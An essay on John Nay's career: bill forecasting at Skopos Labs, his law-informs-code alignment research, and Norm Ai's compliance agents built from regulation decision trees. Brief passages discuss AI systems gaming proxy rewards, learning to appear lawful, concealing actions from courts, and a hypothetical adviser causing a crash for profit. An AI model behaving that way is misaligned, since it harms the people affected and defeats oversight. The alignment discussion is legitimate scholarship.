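# John Nay and the founding of Norm Ai

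## Forecasting legislation at Vanderbilt and Skopos Labs

Norm Ai is a New York company that turns regulations into AI agents that check whether documents and actions comply with the law. John Nay, a computer scientist, founded it in 2023 and is its chief executive. The software depends on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task in several steps with some independence. Regulatory compliance is the work a business does to keep its documents and conduct within the rules that apply to it.

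According to Stanford Law School's *John Nay*, a 2017 conference biography, Nay interned for the Majority Leader of the US House of Representatives, earned a degree at the University of Virginia and turned down a Fulbright Scholarship to begin a doctorate at Vanderbilt University. By 2017 he had finished his doctorate and was running Skopos Labs, a start-up that forecast which bills Congress would pass. He was later a postdoctoral fellow at New York University and created its law school's first AI course; the dates of both are not public. By June 2022 he was running the company as an investment business called Brooklyn. He also led research at CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, on using law to teach AI systems what people want.

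### The 2017 model

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills in every two-year term, and about 4% become law. Anyone whose business depends on the outcome has to identify the few that are likely to pass. In *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, published in PLOS ONE in May 2017, Nay set out to estimate every bill's probability of enactment from both its wording and its political circumstances.

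The text half of the model uses word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A small neural network predicts each word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and each error adjusts the numbers. After many passes, words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Nay had already applied the technique to government documents in *Gov2Vec* (Nay, 2016), where he also gave institutions vectors, learned from Supreme Court opinions, presidential actions and summaries of bills. He found that presidents vetoed less often when their vectors were close to those of the sitting Congress (a rank correlation of −0.74). This described institutions, but forecasting with word vectors required a further step, which he took from work by Matt Taddy.

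Nay trained the network separately on bills that had become law and on bills that had failed. Each of the two resulting language models could then score any sentence of a new bill for how well it matched the language of its own group. Bayes' rule converts the two scores into a probability:

P(enacted | sentence) = p·E / (p·E + (1 − p)·F)

Here E is the likelihood of the sentence under the enacted-bill model, F is its likelihood under the failed-bill model, and p is the starting probability. Nay set p to the share of earlier bills from the same chamber that had become law. Suppose p is 4% and a sentence is ten times as likely under the enacted-bill model. The probability of enactment is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.96), or about 29%. Even with such favourable wording, the bill is more likely to fail than to pass, because so few bills pass. Nay averaged the probabilities across a bill's sentences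 to get one figure for its text.

The other half is context, which consists of the share of the chamber that belongs to the sponsor's party, the sponsor's years in Congress and committee positions, the number of co-sponsors, the subject, the month of introduction, and the length of the text. Nay fed these variables, the text score, and a second score from the title alone into three statistical models. The first was a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random samples of the data. The second was a gradient boosted machine, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The third was a form of logistic regression. A final regression set the weight of each model using predictions on bills held back from their training, so that a model would not get more weight for memorising its training data.

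To imitate real use, Nay forecast each Congress's bills with a model trained only on earlier Congresses. He started with the 107th Congress (2001–2003) and ended with the 113th (2013–2015), forecasting 68,863 bills, of which 2,513 became law.

Accuracy is a poor measure of these forecasts because a rule that always predicts failure is right about 96% of the time on these bills, yet misses every law. It also ranks no bill above any other, so it couldn't help a client choose which few hundred of 10,000 pending bills to read. Nay therefore used measures that take the predicted probabilities into account. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen enacted bill a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome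 (1 for enacted, 0 for failed), averaged over all bills, and lower is better. Always predicting failure gives a Brier score of about 0.036, because each missed law has a squared error of 1.

Nay ran the whole test twice, with the earliest text of each bill and with the latest.

| Inputs | AUC, latest data | Brier, latest data | AUC, at introduction | Brier, at introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
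| Text and context | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.85 | 0.029 |
| Text only | 0.93 | 0.027 | 0.76 | 0.035 |
| Context only | 0.87 | 0.028 | 0.83 | 0.031 |
| Chamber's past enactment rate | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.035 |

The 0.96 is more impressive but less useful, because the latest text can partly reveal how far a bill has already advanced. For 87% of the bills, the latest text is still the original because the bill made no progress. A bill whose text has changed has therefore already got further than most, and the model can use that in its forecast. Nay's analysis found one such signal in the latest data, where a text dated to the second year of a Congress raised the forecast, since it could mean that someone was updating the bill.

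For forecasts made when a bill was introduced, the model scored 0.85 using text and context, and 0.83 using context alone. The improvement from adding text was small, though statistically significant given the large number of bills. On the Brier score, text alone did no better at introduction than the chamber's past rate. The Affordable Care Act illustrates why a bill's initial text may add little. It began as a short bill on housing taxes for service members, and the model gave that version a 23% chance of becoming law. The forecast rose to 60% only with the 906-page text that existed shortly before enactment.

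Nay also examined which inputs affected the forecasts. A sponsor from the majority party raised a bill's chances considerably, especially at introduction. Bills on taxation and foreign trade did worst, though some tax bills counted as failures only because Congress had folded their content into other bills. For climate change, the language models associated "impacts" and "effects" with House bills that became law, and "warming" and "global" with House bills that failed. Nay notes that these estimates are not causal, so they give sponsors no reason to expect that changing a bill's wording would improve its chances.

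### PredictGov and the health care bill

Nay founded Skopos Labs with two law professors while he was still a doctoral student, according to Centre for Public Impact's *Inside the legislation lab* (2017). The professors were J.B. Ruhl, who directed Vanderbilt's Program on Law and Innovation, and Oliver Goodenough, who directed the Center for Legal Innovation at Vermont Law School. The exact founding date is not public. The Org's *Oliver Goodenough*, a third-party staff profile and a weak source, lists him at the company from 2016. The three had founded it by 7 April 2017, when Vanderbilt University's *Curious what Congress will do?* (2017) introduced its website, PredictGov. Visitors could look up any pending bill, see a probability that the site recalculated every 24 hours, and compare the bill with similar past bills. More detailed analysis required a subscription.

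Nay chose Congress partly for practical reasons. He told the Centre for Public Impact that legislation mattered a great deal and that much of the data was already public, unlike in other areas of law. He conceded that people who worked on legislation in Washington were "definitely sceptical" of the forecasts, though they more readily accepted that software could sort and group huge amounts of text. He also said that a forecast with its reasons attached could show "what policymakers should or shouldn't do" to improve a bill's chances. That claim went further than his paper had, and the sensitivity analysis cannot support such causal advice.

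Vanderbilt publicised the site with a single forecast. PredictGov had given the American Health Care Act, the Republican replacement for the Affordable Care Act, a 15% chance after the bill's introduction on 20 March 2017. Four days later, House leaders cancelled the vote. In Vanderbilt University's *Recent Ph.D.’s AI platform weighed 100s of variables*, Nay concluded that "evidence-based prediction systems can be helpful in uncertain times".

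This was early, before the House passed a revised version of the bill on 4 May by 217 votes to 213, according to Ballotpedia's *115th Congress on the American Health Care Act of 2017*. In the Senate, amendment 667 to the bill failed by 49 votes to 51, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. The Senate returned the bill to its calendar on 28 July 2017, and LegiScan's *US HB1628* lists it as having died in the chamber. Because the bill never became law, a 15% forecast for enactment was on the right side of 50%, though the same figure would have been badly wrong as a forecast of House passage.

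The bill did not become law, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.15 − 0)², or 0.0225. Had it become law, the score would have been (0.15 − 1)², or 0.7225. A forecaster who knew nothing about the bill and gave it the usual 4% chance would have scored 0.0016, about fourteen times better, so 0.0225 is less impressive than it looks. PredictGov did worse in this one case because it rated the bill's chances well above average, which was reasonable for a priority of the majority party.

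The outcome of one bill can't show whether 15% was a good forecast. Any forecast short of certain passage is compatible with failure, and when a bill fails, the forecaster who gave it the lowest chance always gets the best score. Testing the 15% figure would require gathering all the bills that PredictGov put at about 15% and checking whether about 15 in every 100 became law. Neither Vanderbilt article includes such a tally. The evidence for the method is the test on 68,863 past bills, and the health care bill adds almost nothing to it.

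### Selling the forecasts

By April 2017, GovTrack, a free website for following Congress, displayed Skopos Labs' forecast as a "prognosis" on each bill's page. GovTrack's founder, Josh Tauberer, told Vanderbilt University that the site had about 10 million unique visitors in 2016. Skopos Labs also won a place in a support programme run by the chip maker NVIDIA and came second in a pitch contest at Duke University's Law Tech Lab.

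Skopos Labs reached paying customers through the large legal publishers. On 14 September 2017, Wolters Kluwer (2017) announced that its Federal Developments Knowledge Center, a service for lawyers who follow the federal government, would carry the forecasts, showing each bill's odds of passing its current chamber and of becoming law. Artificial Lawyer's *Wolters Kluwer Uses AI to Predict What Will Become U.S. Law* (2017) reported that the public release followed in October, after a trial earlier that year. Wolters Kluwer (2018) added near real-time alerts in September 2018. The 2017 announcement also lists "automated regulatory document analysis" among Skopos Labs' products, without giving details. Nay returned to this line of work with Norm Ai.

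Marketing figures from this period are hard to interpret. Above the Law's *Can You Predict What Congress Will Do?* (2018) credited the Wolters Kluwer tool with 99 percent accuracy in predicting when a bill will pass. If that means the share of correct predictions across all bills, the tool is three percentage points better than always predicting that a bill will not be enacted, which is right 96 percent of the time. Nay's paper had called accuracy measured this way unsuitable for rare events.

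The second big outlet was Westlaw Edge, the legal research service of Thomson Reuters. Its Legislative Insights tool, which Thomson Reuters (2020) announced on 12 February 2020, used Skopos Labs technology and more than 250 factors to estimate each bill's probability of enactment, and it tagged the industries that the bill would affect. State Net, a rival service, already had a forecasting tool, though to the knowledge of the reviewer in LawNext's *Will That Bill Pass?* (2020) it did not predict affected industries. A Thomson Reuters executive called Skopos Labs' capabilities "impressive", but Thomson Reuters was an early investor in the company through its venture fund. The date and size of that investment are not public. Skopos Labs also claimed a global investment bank and venture capital funds among its backers, according to Legaltech Hub's *Skopos Labs*.

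### From Congress to portfolios

An investor can use a good forecast of legislation more directly than a lawyer can. If share prices are slow to reflect what Congress is about to do, whoever knows first can trade before the rest of the market. Skopos Labs made this its pitch to asset managers. FinTech Sandbox's *Skopos Labs, Inc*, an undated company profile, describes a platform built around "the largest source of market inefficiency, public policy", with data feeds for lawyers, corporations and asset managers. A market is inefficient when prices fail to reflect available information. The claim that public policy is the largest source of inefficiency is best read as a sales line, because the profile gives no measurement to support it.

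The investment business that grew out of the company had little to do with Congress. It was run through a subsidiary, SkopeAI, LLC, which later became Brooklyn Investment Group. Brooklyn's *Form CRS* (2023), a disclosure that investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, records the old name. The date of the change is not public, but it was before June 2022. According to the same filing, Brooklyn used AI to identify topics that interested a client and then suggested a portfolio of stocks to match. It charged 0.50% of assets a year. Brooklyn's main product became direct indexing, in which the client owns the individual shares of an index instead of a fund that holds them. This lets the manager leave out companies the client dislikes and sell losing positions to reduce the client's tax bill. Language processing was the part of the original technology that visibly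 carried over.

Erkko Etula brought financial experience as a former managing director at Goldman Sachs and, before that, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to Nuveen's *Erkko Etula*, he co-founded both Brooklyn Investment Group and its parent in 2021. A joint announcement on 2 June 2022 with Apex Fintech Solutions (2022), which supplied custody and trading services, listed Nay as chief executive, Etula as chief investment officer and both as co-founders. By 6 December 2023, when Nuveen (2023) launched two portfolios developed with Brooklyn, Etula was chief executive. Nay had become chairman after June 2022, but the exact date is not public. For a time he was chairman while also running his next company, which is named as Nomos AI in an undated biography in Technical.ly's *Author Archives*.

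Although Brooklyn's founding date is 2021, it was legally a trading name of Skopos Labs, the company that Nay, Ruhl and Goodenough had founded to forecast bills. When the parent company announced new funding from Atypical Ventures, S&P Global and others in December 2024, Brooklyn Artificial Intelligence Research (2024) described itself as a "d/b/a [doing business as] of Skopos Labs, Inc." The Apex Fintech Solutions announcement is consistent with this, since it credits the parent with five years of work on its AI by mid-2022, which goes back to 2017. The Org lists Goodenough as Brooklyn's chief compliance officer from 2021.

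Nuveen, the investment manager of the pension provider TIAA, took a minority stake in Brooklyn with TIAA Ventures in 2023. On 17 June 2025 Nuveen (2025) announced that it was buying all of Brooklyn Investment Group and its parent company. The price is not public. TIAA also became an investor in Norm Ai. Investment Management Deals Blog's *Nuveen to Acquire Brooklyn* (2025) put Brooklyn's assets under management in May 2025 at about $522.71 million, whereas Nay's 2026 conference biography at Stanford Law School describes Brooklyn's investment adviser as managing "billions of dollars". Growth since the sale or a broader way of counting might explain the difference.

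That biography calls Nay the founding chief executive of Brooklyn Artificial Intelligence, Inc. An earlier one, also from Stanford Law School and dated 2024, calls him the founding chief executive of Brooklyn Investment Group. Neither mentions Skopos Labs or forecasting legislation, so a reader who starts with them would think Nay's first company was an investment platform.

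## Research at Stanford CodeX on teaching AI through law

Nay's earlier work at Skopos Labs used AI to predict which bills would become law. At Stanford, he studied what AI could learn from existing law. He did this research at CodeX, a legal informatics centre that the university's law school and computer science department run together. Legal informatics is the study of how computers can represent, analyse and apply law.

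Nay had already spoken at CodeX's fifth annual conference, on 6 April 2017, as chief executive of Skopos Labs. Above the Law (2017) lists him on a panel about predicting legal outcomes from data. A separate panel, which included CodeX's research director Michael Genesereth, discussed the older method of programming legal rules directly.

Nay later became a non-residential fellow. The starting date is not public, but the project was under way by September 2022, when he posted its main paper. According to Stanford Law School's *A Legal Informatics Approach to Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans*, Nay leads the project, and neither CodeX nor the university endorses it. The research overlapped with his work at Brooklyn.

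### The argument of *Law Informs Code*

The project concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with people's intentions and values. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) proposed using law for this purpose. Nay posted 14 versions of the paper between 14 September 2022 and 16 May 2023, and the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property published it in 2023. *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (Nay, 2025) restated the argument more briefly.

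The argument starts with reward training, in which an AI system receives a score for each action it takes in a given situation and learns to act in ways that score highly. Nobody can write down the right score for every action in every situation, and training covers only a small sample of the situations the system will later meet. The score therefore only approximates what people want, and a system that optimizes it hard enough will often sacrifice whatever the score leaves out.

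People who write contracts have the same difficulty, because they can't foresee everything that may happen between them, and legislators can't foresee every case a statute will apply to. According to Nay, contracts and statutes work anyway because law has developed ways to fill the gaps. One is to use standards as well as rules. "Do not drive more than 60 miles per hour" is a rule, and it gives the wrong answer for a driver taking a dying passenger to hospital. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, which covers that case and others that nobody listed. Courts decide what is reasonable in particular disputes, and their published opinions guide later decisions. Nay concludes that AI systems should learn legal standards, methods of interpretation and past decisions, and use them in situations their instructions don't cover.

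For people, rules take a lot of work to write but are easy to follow, whereas a standard leaves everyone less sure whether a court will approve of what they did. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, argued that the balance of effort is reversed for AI. Learning a standard from many past cases takes a lot of work, but a system that has learned it can easily apply it to new situations. That makes an answer easier to reach, but it is no more certain that a court would agree with it. Even a speed limit needs interpretation when someone turns it into code. In an experiment Nay cited, 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits, and their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations for the same driving data.

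Most research on AI and law has a different focus. One branch studies how to apply law to AI and its developers, for instance who should pay when a self-driving car causes an accident. Another, which includes the Skopos Labs forecasts, studies how AI can help lawyers and officials. Nay's title, *Law Informs Code*, reverses "Code Is Law", the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase for how software governs behaviour online. Nay values court judgments for the information they carry about acceptable conduct, and leaves the enforcement of law against AI out of scope. He places himself in the tradition of the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described law as a prediction of what courts will do. He also insists that only people should make law, since law written by AI would no longer record human values.

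Nay proposes using contracts and standards to align an AI system with the person it serves, and public law, the statutes and regulations that bind everyone, to align it with society. He accepts that aligning systems only with the people they serve would probably make the wider world less safe, because some people would direct a loyal and capable system against others. Public law mostly restricts what a system may do, and Nay leaves open how far it could also supply goals worth pursuing.

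### Fiduciary duty and the AI financial adviser

Nay's main example of a standard is fiduciary duty, the duty to act in another person's interest. Company directors owe it to shareholders, and investment advisers owe it to clients. An ordinary contract allows each side to pursue its own interests, but a fiduciary must put the other person first, because the fiduciary has more power or knowledge. The duty consists of care and loyalty. Nay compares care to an AI system's ability to do useful work, and loyalty to whether the system faithfully pursues the person's ends.

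Nay imagines a client who asks an AI adviser to "optimize my wealth for retirement". The adviser maximises her expected wealth, which leads it to take enormous risks. For example, a strategy with a 10% chance of producing $20 million and a 90% chance of leaving nothing has twice the expected value of one that reliably produces $1 million, but it ruins nine clients out of ten. The designers therefore change the goal to maximising the probability of a comfortable minimum. The next version reaches that minimum on paper, but with assets the client can't sell without collapsing their price. In the third version, the client also tells the adviser to serve as her fiduciary. Courts have ruled on many alleged breaches of fiduciary duty, and the adviser can use those rulings to work out what she would object to.

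The story illustrates the idea well but isn't evidence for it, because Nay assumes that the third adviser has already learned the standard and complies with it. It also shows why he needs public law. One of his hypothetical advisers bets against shares and then causes a plane crash that will make them fall. Criminal law forbids this, but loyalty to the client doesn't obviously rule it out. Nay knew the setting, since Brooklyn's business was investment advice.

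### Tests of language models

Nay tested whether language models could recognise a breach of fiduciary duty. Fastcase, a legal data provider, exported more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned such a breach, and Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the duty most extensively. He had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, break each opinion into steps, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of that action. The same model filtered out opinions it rated as unhelpful, which left just over 500, with a median of seven steps each. Nay gave the models under test the situation and the action, and they had to predict whether the court's view was positive or negative.

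*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) used a task closer to Skopos Labs' old business. Nay gave a model the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of itself from its annual report, and had it judge whether the bill was relevant to the company. The test used 485 pairs of bills and companies. Both papers date from January 2023.

| Model | Fiduciary test, accuracy | Lobbying test, accuracy |
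|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | about 50% | 70.9% |
| curie (2020) | 27% | not tested |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 52.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 75.1% |

The fiduciary scores probably overstate what the models knew about law. Nay's example, a case about the M&T Bank retirement plan, describes one of the bank's actions as having "failed to monitor the Plan's investments". A reader with no legal training would guess from this wording that the court took a negative view. Several steps also describe the plaintiffs' allegations, which a US judge generally assumes are true early in a lawsuit, so a negative label need not mean that the court found a breach. The top-scoring model had also written the test data, which paralegals had not yet checked, and Nay called the results provisional. Curie's 27% is odd too, because it is lower than the score expected from random guessing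 among the three allowed answers (the third was "unsure"). Curie also didn't give the requested confidence scores, which suggests that it had trouble following the instructions.

In the lobbying test, the better model classified about 20 more of the 485 pairs correctly than a rule of always answering "not relevant". As with the forecasts of bills, accuracy understates the model's ability, and the letters it drafted are more revealing. For Alkermes, a drug company, it wrote to the sponsor of a bill that would make Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, negotiate drug prices. The first letter supported the bill and praised its effect on prices, an unusual position for a drug maker. Nay then added to the prompt that the company wanted profits and little regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for changes really meant to benefit the company. The second letter asked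 that negotiators take research and marketing costs into account, and presented this as a way to make prices fair.

Nay saw this as a threat to his own programme. Firms have reason to automate lobbying and supervise it less over time, and the resulting laws could drift from what citizens want even if no AI system has that goal. AI that learned its values from such laws would then be learning partly from other AI. He acknowledged that cheap lobbying might also help charities and individual citizens, who can afford less of it now.

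The third test covered tax law, which is structured enough for a computer to generate and mark thousands of questions. In *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys*, Nay, Karamardian and colleagues (2023) found that each successive OpenAI release did better. With suitable prompting and the right legal texts, the models could reach high accuracy, but not the level of expert tax lawyers.

These scores are now out of date, and by August 2025 researchers were setting much harder tasks. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) asked the most advanced models to check strategies for reducing US tax, fill in missing steps, and devise complete strategies. One model found a strategy that appeared to be new. This takes more ability than predicting a court's verdict from a loaded description, and it supports Nay's expectation that legal ability would grow with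 general ability. It also bears out a danger he acknowledged, that AI could find loopholes and exploit them aggressively. Blair-Stanek and colleagues present the ability as a help to tax agencies, but a taxpayer's adviser could use it just as well.

### Objections to law as a source of values

Nay wants law to be the main guide for AI, with ethics as a supplement. He argues that philosophers have no agreed ethical theory precise enough to build into a machine, and no accepted way to test one or settle disputes about it. If developers chose a theory anyway, the public would have no reason to accept it and no procedure for revising it as moral views changed. With law, courts settle disputes, and the public can make changes through elections and amendments. Nay also argues that companies will adopt law-informed AI more readily than AI that puts morality ahead of profit, because they want to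 avoid liability. This argument depends on enforcement, which the rest of his case leaves out, because a company that expects to escape punishment gains much less from a system that keeps to the law.

Nay concedes that law also reflects who holds power, and calls it "not a perfect aggregation of human values", but he argues that it is still the most democratic record of those values available. Legislators who misjudge public opinion risk their seats, while polls cover only mainstream issues and their results change with the wording of the question. His own forecasting research weakens this argument. A bill's chances depended so much on whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party that its failure is poor evidence that citizens opposed it.

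To deal with laws that carry old injustices, Nay suggests giving less weight to areas of law that have been slow to catch up with current views. Whoever set those weights would need the same authority to judge values that Nay denies to developers who choose an ethical theory, so I think this is the weakest of his replies.

Law also doesn't cover much that people care about, and it permits a good deal that is wrong. The second Alkermes letter, for example, gives public-spirited reasons for a self-interested request, which is ordinary lobbying and generally legal. Nay would let each user choose an ethical framework for the system to apply where the law gives no guidance. This protects the user's values better than other people's, since a user who sees nothing wrong with misleading people can choose a framework that permits it. In the longer term, Nay thinks citizens should make their laws as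 moral as they can, which would matter more once AI learned from them.

The proposal covers only US law so far. Nay says that it presupposes democracy, and he suggests looking for features that legal systems share across cultures. An AI system with users in many countries would encounter conflicting laws, some made by unelected governments. His appeal to democratic legitimacy does not explain how the system should treat those laws.

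### Knowing the law and following it

Nay's three tests measured knowledge of the law, but a system can know the law thoroughly and still break it. Nay acknowledged that being a fiduciary involves much more than predicting judgments. He proposed training models with court judgments as the reward, but did not do this in the paper. Such training would also bring back the problem his argument began with, because a court's predicted approval is another stand-in for what people want. A system could learn to do what looks acceptable in a written opinion.

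Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who commented on drafts of the fiduciary paper, has focused on whether AI systems are disposed to obey the law. An AI system that always does what its user wants will commit crimes for a user who wants crimes. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore proposed agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Their article, *Law-Following AI*, appears under May 2025 in *Research*, the institute's list of publications. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (January 2026), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, also treats compliance with legal rules and the use of legal methods of reasoning as separate lines of research. Progress on legal reasoning doesn't guarantee progress on compliance. A model that reasons well enough to find a new tax strategy may still offer it to a client when it shouldn't.

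Nay argues that law could help control AI systems more capable than people. Judges already rule on medicine, engineering and finance without being experts, so a human court could remain the final authority on whether an AI system had met a legal standard. No comparable body can settle a dispute about ethics. But courts depend on someone noticing the harm and bringing evidence of it, so a system that concealed its actions might never come before one.

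In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in Science in 2023, Nay and the Vanderbilt law professor Daniel Gervais argued that entities not directed by humans might soon enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject. They thought existing law was readier for this than many people assumed. Giving AI a legal form, such as a company, would give people a defendant to sue when the AI caused harm. They combined this with the older proposal to build knowledge of law into AI agents, and also proposed training other AI agents to check compliance.

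The stated aim of the research narrowed over time. In the lobbying paper of January 2023, Nay wrote that the most ambitious goal of work on AI and law should be to embed legal concepts and standards "into AI". The October 2025 restatement replaced that phrase with "specialized Legal AI and Regulatory AI systems". By then Nay was chief executive of a company that sold such systems. Building a specialised system to check the work of other systems is more modest than teaching every AI system to respect the law, and the result is easier to sell. It also moves the problem of disposition, because the checker needs legal knowledge but someone else has to make sure that the system it checks acts on the verdict.

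## Founding Norm Ai and turning regulations into agents

Norm Ai, the company that sells these checkers, dates from the middle of 2023. Coverager's *Regulatory compliance platform Norm Ai raises $27 million* gives the year, and SiliconANGLE's *Norm Ai nabs $120M at $1.2B valuation* (July 2026) puts the founding three years earlier. The best evidence for the month is Norm Ai's June 2024 announcement of its second funding round, in which the company wrote that it had raised more than $38 million over the previous 11 months. That sum includes both rounds, of $11.1 million and $27 million, so the first investors probably committed their money around July 2023. The company may have existed before then, so July is only an estimate of the founding date.

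The company's earliest known name is Nomos AI (*nomos* is Greek for law or custom). Nay's undated biography at Technical.ly uses that name, and a nearly identical one from Stanford Law School has "Norm AI" in its place, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same company. Nay was using the new name in public by January 2024, but the old one still appears in legal documents. SiliconANGLE gives the legal name as Nomos Ai Inc., and edgar.tools' *Nomos AI completes $120 million equity offering under Rule 506(b)* (2026), a summary of a securities filing, describes Nomos AI, Inc. as a Delaware corporation. SiliconANGLE calls Nay a co-founder, but it names no other founder, and the company's own pages call him the founder.

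### The pitch

Nay described the product in public before he announced it. On 1 November 2023, in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, Gervais and Nay (2023) warned that some US states allow a limited liability company to have no human members, so an AI system could end up running one. Courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, so such a business could operate nationwide even if only one state allowed it. Gervais and Nay wanted developers to train AI systems on law, and they proposed separate "AI compliance agents" that would help an organisation follow the law automatically. The author note lists Nay's Stanford fellowship but not the company he had founded to build such agents.

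Nay (2024) made the commercial case in a founding essay on 23 January 2024, the day the company publicly announced itself. The essay presents one product as the answer to two problems. The first is the burden of regulation, which Nay calls "sludge". He writes that over 50 years the number of restrictive words in the US Code of Federal Regulations rose from 400,000 to more than a million, and that Americans now spend over 10 billion hours a year on official paperwork, or about 30 hours per resident.

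The word count measures how much regulation exists, but it is a poor guide to what any one firm spends on compliance, since many of the rules don't apply to it. Valdich, Zec and colleagues at Citi Ventures estimate this spending more directly in *Investing in Norm Ai to Transform Regulatory Compliance with Generative AI*. They report that the average US firm spends between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, which is $130,000 to $330,000 a year for a firm with a $10 million wage bill. Citi Ventures invested in the June 2024 round, so they had an interest in a large number. Nay also suggests that cheaper compliance could let the government regulate more at a lower cost to society. If agencies did add more rules, firms would spend less on each one but have more of them to follow, so the total burden might not fall.

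The second problem is that AI systems are starting to act on their own and need limits. As in his Stanford research, Nay takes those limits from law, because he argues that public policy reflects "our society's collective will". This is harder to defend for regulations than for statutes, because appointed officials write regulations under powers delegated by the legislature. In Nay's plan, a business would let its AI agents handle marketing or customer service, and a Norm Ai agent would check each action against the law. This was still a forecast in January 2024. According to the essay, Norm Ai's agents then worked mainly alongside human compliance teams, so customers were buying a solution to the first problem.

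Nay says that his earlier research shaped how the company builds its products, and that previously running an AI company "in a highly regulated environment" led him to automate compliance. The essay's wording supports the first claim, because its "societal-AI alignment problem" is what the CodeX project description at Stanford Law School calls "society-AI alignment". The second claim rests only on Nay's word, but it is plausible because Brooklyn's investment adviser was registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and had to follow the SEC's rules.

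His Stanford research had covered both contracts and public law, but the company took up only public law. Nay said in Bloomberg Law's *Norm AI Raised $11.1 Million With Aim to Aid Compliance Chiefs* (2024) that embedding society's values in AI is "only possible through leveraging public law". Public law also made more commercial sense. Nay acknowledged in a public lecture, reported in Vanderbilt Law School's *Converting Regulations into AI Agents*, that representing a regulation takes "a lot of upfront work". The company can reuse that work for every firm subject to the regulation, whereas most contracts bind only two or three parties.

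### From regulation to decision tree

Nay's approach to checking a document with a language model was to break the regulation, for instance a 600-page PDF from an agency, into units small enough for the model to judge one at a time. He told Bloomberg Law that giving a model the document and the full regulation and asking whether the document complied was "way too complicated" for the models of the time, which would "fall over immediately".

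The next step is to arrange these units in a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines what comes next. If a document isn't an advertisement, for example, the questions about advertisements don't apply. Norm Ai developed its own language for writing these trees, and its software runs them as programs. The trees can be large, and Healy (2026), who heads the company's legal engineering, describes frameworks with hundreds of components.

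Lawyers then add guidance to the questions. Nay wanted them to build the agents themselves, because some of a rule's meaning can get lost when a lawyer explains it to a programmer, as happens in most software projects. The company therefore gave the lawyers a tool that required no programming. Before the agent saw any documents, a lawyer could open a question in the tree and write down how to interpret a term or what a law firm had advised. Healy adds that from late 2024 each question could have a base layer shared by all clients and a second layer for one client's policies and appetite for risk.

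When a document arrives, ordinary code handles what it can, such as counting or comparing dates, and the program sends questions of judgment to a language model. This division closely follows Nay's academic work. In the 2025 restatement of his Stanford research, Nay compares a legal rule to an "if-then" statement in code, and a legal standard to a method that learns from examples and gives approximate answers. He adds that most legal provisions fall between the two, which is a reason to use both techniques on the same regulation.

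Finally, the agent reports each finding with the provision behind it. A compliance officer can follow the agent's path through the tree to see where it reached its conclusion. A single answer from a model would be much harder to check, because a written explanation might not match how the model arrived at its answer.

### An illustrative check of an advertisement

The SEC's marketing rule, rule 206(4)-1, governs how investment advisers advertise. Norm Ai has not published its tree for this rule, so the following example only illustrates the method.

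Suppose an adviser emails 200 people to invite them to become clients. The adviser writes that the firm's growth portfolio, which is 12 years old, returned 12% a year before fees over the last five years, and that the firm bought shares in a chip maker before they tripled. The adviser charges 1% of assets a year.

| Question | How the agent answers it | Answer | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the email offer advisory services to more than one person? | Code counts recipients; a model identifies the offer | Yes, so it is an advertisement | Definition of "advertisement" |
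| Did a real portfolio achieve the 12%? | Model | Yes, so the questions on hypothetical results do not apply | Definition of "hypothetical performance" |
| Does a return after fees accompany the return before fees? | Model finds the figures; code checks for both | No: violation | (d)(1) |
| Does the email give one-, five- and ten-year returns? | Code | No, only five years: violation | (d)(2) |
| Is the mention of the chip maker fair and balanced? | Model, with a lawyer's guidance | Doubtful: refer to a person | (a)(5) |

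The definitions come from the rule's text, published in the Federal Register as *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021). The third question matters because fees compound. At 12% a year, $10,000 grows to $17,623 in five years. If the adviser takes 1% of the balance at the end of each year, the client has $16,760, or $863 less. The adviser can correct this by adding the return after fees, about 10.9% a year, in a form that is easy to compare with the first figure. Adding the one- and ten-year returns deals with the fourth question.

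The fifth has no such mechanical fix. The email names one successful purchase and no failures, which may give a misleading picture of the firm's skill. A lawyer might instruct the model to object whenever an advertisement mentions only successful investments and does not explain how the adviser chose them. Two lawyers could disagree about whether adding a sentence of context would make the email fair.

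### Where errors can enter

One way a tree could go wrong is by encoding a misreading of the same rule. Suppose existing clients have paid 0.5% a year and new ones will pay 1%. A footnote in the SEC's explanation of the rule says that the adviser "must use a model fee" reflecting the higher charge. Some advisers took this as a flat ban on showing returns after the fees that clients had actually paid. The agency's staff disagreed in January 2026. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2021), a page of staff answers that they continue to update, says that whether an adviser may show such returns depends on the facts of each advertisement, including its disclosures. A tree with the flat ban built in would reject advertisements that the staff might accept. A mistake in the shared layer of a tree would affect every client, while a human reviewer's misreading would affect only the documents that person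 reviewed.

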